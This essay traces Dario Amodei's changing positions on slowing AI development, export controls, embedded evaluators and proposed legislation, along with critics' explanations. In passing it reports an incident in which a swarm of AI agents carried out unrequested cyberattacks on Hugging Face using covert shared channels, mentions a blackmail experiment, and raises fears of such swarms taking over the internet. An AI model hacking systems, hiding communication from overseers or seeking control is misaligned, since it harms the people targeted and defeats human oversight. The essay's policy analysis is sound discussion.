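In August 2025 Amodei rejected a pause as impossible. He went further in "The Adolescence of Technology", where he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will build it nearly as fast. He said that if every company in the democracies slowed down, "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree", authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI was too valuable to them and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal.

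Amodei saw room only for a "slight moderation" in AI development, which export controls were supposed to make possible. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and China depends on foreign technology to make them. He argued that democracies could hold China back for a few years by refusing to sell it the chips and the machines that make them. They could then "spend" some of that lead on building AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. He also rejected the argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, because he thought China would develop its own chip industry anyway and that sales would give China a big boost in the meantime.

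In June, Amodei described the stakes as higher, writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that shares chips freely among its members, denies them to adversaries and gradually admits countries that meet its standards.

Anthropic had also started to talk about slowing down. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a sceptical blog post from early June, quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, so that society and alignment research could keep up. The blogger found the proposal convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars. Scientific American reported that Anthropic would spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether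 a coordinated slowdown could work. In July Amodei signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", a name he later used for his own plan.

### The September essay

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but added that progress would still seem fast.

The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He wrote that this had drastically sped up AI progress since roughly that summer, and that it could make AI advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but Amodei thought an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He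 feared such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He also refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, since milder versions had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first step, AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. These evaluators check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Banks already have similar resident supervisors. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support. In the third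 step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The next day Amodei compared the evaluators to food inspectors in a CBS interview, which 龙 summarises in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. The interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with such a fast-changing technology. Amodei replied that the inspectors could tell companies what speed they can keep up with, and that this might help set the speed limit. He also opposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, because a complete ban would give up AI's medical benefits.

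People had called for a pause since 2023, when an open letter asked for one lasting six months. Amodei says a pause made little sense then because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not act coherently in the world, and they weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

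This is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 case for studying the most capable models, but it doesn't explain his position in January 2026. Researchers had plenty to do with extra time by then, as the blackmail experiment showed, but he objected that getting that time was impossible.

### What changed between January and September

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) calls the September essay a reversal, and it did reverse Amodei's position on substantial slowing. In January he had said that slowing would fail even if companies agreed to it or governments ordered it, but in September he asked companies to agree to it and governments to help. An extra year or two is also far more than a "slight moderation" when he expects powerful AI within a couple of years.

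He also became less sceptical about international agreements. In January he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop. In September he wanted to try coordinating with them, and in November he named China and welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. This change was smaller than the first, because he never predicted that the talks would succeed, and he was asking China to coordinate on safety rather than to stop.

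Amodei kept much of his January position. He still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thought it was possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also still supported export controls and a democratic lead in AI, and his slowdown depends on both. If the controls hold China back by a few years, the democracies can slow down by one or two and stay ahead. In January he wanted to use a little of that lead to slow down, and the September plan would use more of it.

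The plan therefore depends on its assumptions about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, makes the more practical objection that it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. This objection is harder to answer than Bauschard's, because Amodei wants Beijing's cooperation on safety while he works to deny China advanced chips.

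In January Amodei had also said that stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and that the danger would have to be specific enough for legislators to write rules about it. Mythos Preview provided that evidence for cyberattacks. For loss of control, the Hugging Face incident was concrete evidence because it happened outside a staged experiment, but the claim that catastrophe was imminent still rested on Amodei's forecast for the next six to twelve months. His other reason was that AI was speeding up AI research. He had already written this in January, but in September he added that the effect had become much stronger. According to 龙's summary, he told CBS that even he had not really grasped what progress this fast would feel like.

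Better evidence of danger justifies a greater effort to slow down, but it doesn't make slowing down more feasible. Authoritarian states had as much reason to keep developing AI in September as in January. Embedded evaluators help with enforcement among companies that admit them, which answers part of the January objection. For China, Amodei was still relying on export controls and on talks that might fail.

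### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Its five principles go well beyond the June proposal, and *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises most of them.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can misbehave or fall into a thief's hands before its release.
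2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. It would have to follow a defined procedure, so that it couldn't make arbitrary and secretive decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the access that Anthropic had already promised to give.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.
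5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a certain level of ability without safety and security to match.

For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered a cap on the computing power companies use for capabilities research. A cap would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. Under ability thresholds, a company can proceed once its safeguards are good enough, so it has a reason to work on them. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

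The 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy followed the same logic. It required Anthropic to stop if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February because its rivals weren't bound by it. Amodei now wanted the government to impose a similar rule on all of them.

He did not want a federal law to replace stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This extends his position of June 2025, when he opposed banning state laws without a federal law to replace them. He also thought that complying with the rules should not by itself exempt a company from liability for harm. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names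 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but a bill would still need the president's signature.

Anthropic took some first steps without waiting for a law. It adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, which is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

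He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, Anthropic gave up a sizeable part of a typical lead, after saying in February that it would not promise to do so alone. But the company chose the length of the delay itself and can end it at any time, whereas the 2023 policy specified in advance when it had to stop.

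## How observers explain the changes

Amodei's reasons for choosing a six-week delay partly determine whether it is a sacrifice or a gesture, and observers disagree about his motives for most of what he has said since 2023. Some think his beliefs stayed the same and he changed what he stressed. Others think that he learned something, that his positions are good for business, or that he sees the danger but does too little about it. A last group thinks the danger is mostly imaginary.

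### The same beliefs in a different climate

Amodei claims to have been consistent. At the end of his January 2026 essay, in lines that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he says he has always tried to tell the truth about AI and is now doing so "more explicitly and with greater urgency". Near the beginning, he explains why he chooses his words carefully. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people who worried about AI got the most attention and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He says it was clear even then that a backlash would follow. Someone whose fears had not changed could reasonably express them more forcefully in some years than in others.

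Mowshowitz, who found the January essay consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, noticed that the essay included nothing about preparing to slow AI down in case that became necessary. He guessed that Amodei could not risk being seen discussing such preparations, so the omission was little evidence of Amodei's views. Eight months later, Amodei discussed these preparations at length.

The guess looks good in hindsight, but in January Amodei argued that slowing down would fail, rather than just keeping quiet about it. Either he changed his mind by September, or he wrote something in January that he didn't believe, which would be hard to reconcile with always having tried to tell the truth.

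### He learned something

Amodei says he made his 2026 proposals because the facts changed. In June he pointed to the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. In September he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" because of faster AI research and the Hugging Face incident.

Other people became more alarmed at the same time, including some with no AI company to promote. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and that it discovered this access only after the models had hacked Hugging Face. He still did not think a lab should stop work on its own, but he was "a lot less confident" of that than two weeks earlier. This makes it believable that the incident changed Amodei's mind too.

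### Good for business

The most common charge against Amodei is regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported exempting small companies from California's law, and that hurting startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. This answers the charge about startups, but the exemption doesn't help companies that are big enough to fall under the rules and are still trying to catch up with Anthropic.

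Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar accusation in Paris in June 2025. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that Amodei considers AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology, and said he wanted a race to the top that included other companies. Huang has his own interest in the dispute, because Amodei wants to stop Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China.

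Some journalists have suspected marketing. Quartz wrote that the January essay "also reads as a positioning statement", because Amodei heads a leading AI company and was warning about the trillions of dollars at stake in AI.

In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo that gave the critics a stronger case. In it, Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had refused Saudi money a year earlier on national-security grounds, and Amodei had argued in public that democracies must keep autocracies from leading in AI. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much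 harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He distinguished taking investment from building large datacenters in the Gulf, which he still opposed. He also predicted that people would call the company hypocritical. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round that September.

The memo doesn't prove that Amodei's warnings are insincere. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that it needs frontier models for its safety work, and frontier models are expensive. But this argument can justify almost any compromise that brings in enough money.

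The sums became much larger on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders now has a stake worth over $20 billion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors and is supposed to protect the company's mission, but the co-founders can dissolve the trust if they are unanimous and most voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over, for example, whether to hold back a model for extra tests.

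Anthropic presents its reputation for caution as a risk to investors as well as an attraction. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned its stance on safety could bring heightened scrutiny and disproportionate regulation. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity, although the Pentagon had already shown by then that the risk was real.

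### He sees the danger and doesn't do enough

Some critics share Amodei's fears. One of them, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who decides to build superintelligence because others would do it worse takes on an even greater duty to change the situation that forces the choice. Soares isn't sure whether building it can be right in those circumstances, but he is sure that Anthropic's leaders are not doing everything they could to change them. He also complains that Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans.

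This group had already been unhappy with the January essay. In the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but Mowshowitz thought the remedies were the weak part. He read the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would race anyway, and broadly agreed with criticisms by Oliver Habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, three well-known writers on AI risk. He credited Greenblatt with the point that the essay hardly considers what comes after a "country of geniuses", even though such a country would immediately start building something much smarter than itself.

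Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, makes the sharper criticism that the burden of proof was reversed between 2023, when Anthropic planned to assume the worst until evidence showed otherwise, and January 2026, when Amodei asked for stronger evidence of danger. He is partly right. The 2023 statement was about how Anthropic should act, whereas Amodei was mainly discussing laws that would bind everybody, and it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before coercing other people. But Anthropic loosened its own rules the following month, which supports Stewart's point.

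The September essay moved closer to these critics' views but did not satisfy them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, wrote that Amodei "wants it both ways", because he believes his company can control systems that he says are getting harder to control. She thought he should stop research on AI that builds its own successors. Leading scientists set a precedent in biology in 1974, when they agreed to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments. She also doubted that stopping would ruin Anthropic, because most businesses have not yet worked out how to use the models they can already buy.

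In August Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause from Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Meta. His letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause. The company had dropped that promise six months earlier.

The disagreement about stopping alone is over what rivals would do next. Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected them to carry on. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks this misdescribes the situation. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that AI has become so dangerous that it is no longer rational for anyone to do this research at a leading lab, and that if one lab stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. On his view, the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does. No lab has tried stopping alone, so there is little evidence for either view. But Altman publicly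 agreed with Amodei in September about the need to slow down, which suggests that rivals respond to more than the chance to get ahead.

Mowshowitz had a related objection to the November essay. Amodei says careful companies can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz thinks he has to say this because the race to the top makes no sense otherwise. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks rivals who copy both its practices and its speed will just reach the dangerous stage of AI development sooner.

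### A coalition against Anthropic

The day before the share listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include Soares and Irving, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the founders of PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers mainly objected that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it gave up its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

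The organisers are right that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The statement's claim that the company weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the change in a blog post. On lobbying, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Anthropic's opposition to enforcement before harm occurs and to independent agencies. Anthropic's letter about California's SB 1047 confirms both, although the company later supported three state laws.

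The coalition's members disagree more than its statement suggests. Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting too much regulation, and the Center for AI Safety accuses it of allowing too little. Both accusations could be true if Anthropic backed light rules that it could easily meet and resisted heavier ones. But nothing Amodei does next can satisfy both people who want AI research to stop and people who want it to speed up.

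At the Nasdaq stock exchange the next morning, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure", NPR reported. Eleven days later he published the essay with the training delay.

### Those who reject the premise

Other critics think Amodei's course is wrong because AI is not dangerous in the way he thinks. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to run cyberattacks, Yann LeCun told a worried senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused them of using dubious studies to get openly available models regulated out of existence. LeCun has long argued that language models like Claude will not lead to human-level intelligence. His dismissal of the cyber risk looks less credible since the Hugging Face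 incident.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, denies that self-improving software will become all-powerful. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, the group replied that governments would not trust one another enough to keep to it and that no one could force a powerful state to comply. Amodei had said much the same in January. The group also fears that his talk of national security encourages the United States to treat and control AI as a weapon. That objection doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, and it applies directly to his argument that democracies should lead in AI.

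### Checking the explanations against four decisions

These explanations imply different things about when Amodei would change position and what he would give up by doing so. If his beliefs were steady, his new proposals should resemble old ones and appear when they become politically feasible. If he follows evidence, they should appear soon after relevant events. If he is serving Anthropic, they should put little burden on the company, or a greater one on its rivals. If he does less than someone with his fears would be expected to do, his words should change more than his company's behaviour, especially where its lead is at stake.

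Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 is the hardest change to explain if Amodei's views follow evidence of danger. Nothing had made AI look safer, and he had published his longest warning a month before. The decision does fit the idea that his beliefs were steady, because it followed the loss of hope for an industry-wide consensus on the risks, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It fits the two hostile explanations at least as well, because it freed Anthropic from a rule that might have forced it to stop while competitors went on.

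In the same week, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is the best evidence against the charge that he only says what suits Anthropic. Agreeing would have been easier, and the refusal led to the supply-chain designation and months in court. It also followed from limits he had set out in January, before the dispute came to a head. Recruiting is a less convincing motive, because Anthropic had easier ways to attract staff than getting blacklisted by the US military, although Amodei himself says that many people join because of its responsible practices.

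Amodei's June 2026 proposal for aviation-style testing fits several explanations, so it does little to show which is right. It followed the discovery of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, as one would expect if he responds to evidence. But it also revived his 2023 request for tests before release, and a rich company can afford such tests more easily than a poorer one. His position in November on the surrounding law is more informative. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both the override and the protection, and Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of him, strongly agreed.

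The training delay is harder to judge. Anthropic lost time against close rivals, and the delay came after months of worrying evidence. But it was short, and Anthropic set its length. The timing also looks awkward, because Lotz reported the delay as news on 30 November, after investors had bought their shares. The investors already had Amodei's general promise to slow down when necessary, so how much the timing matters depends on when Anthropic decided on the delay.

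In these cases Amodei accepted real losses to limit how customers may use Claude, and he supported burdensome rules that would bind Anthropic and its rivals alike. He was much less willing to let those rivals get ahead. The six-week delay is a partial exception, but it was too short to show how far he would go. A better test would come if Anthropic had to hold back a finished model for months while a competitor sold one just as good.
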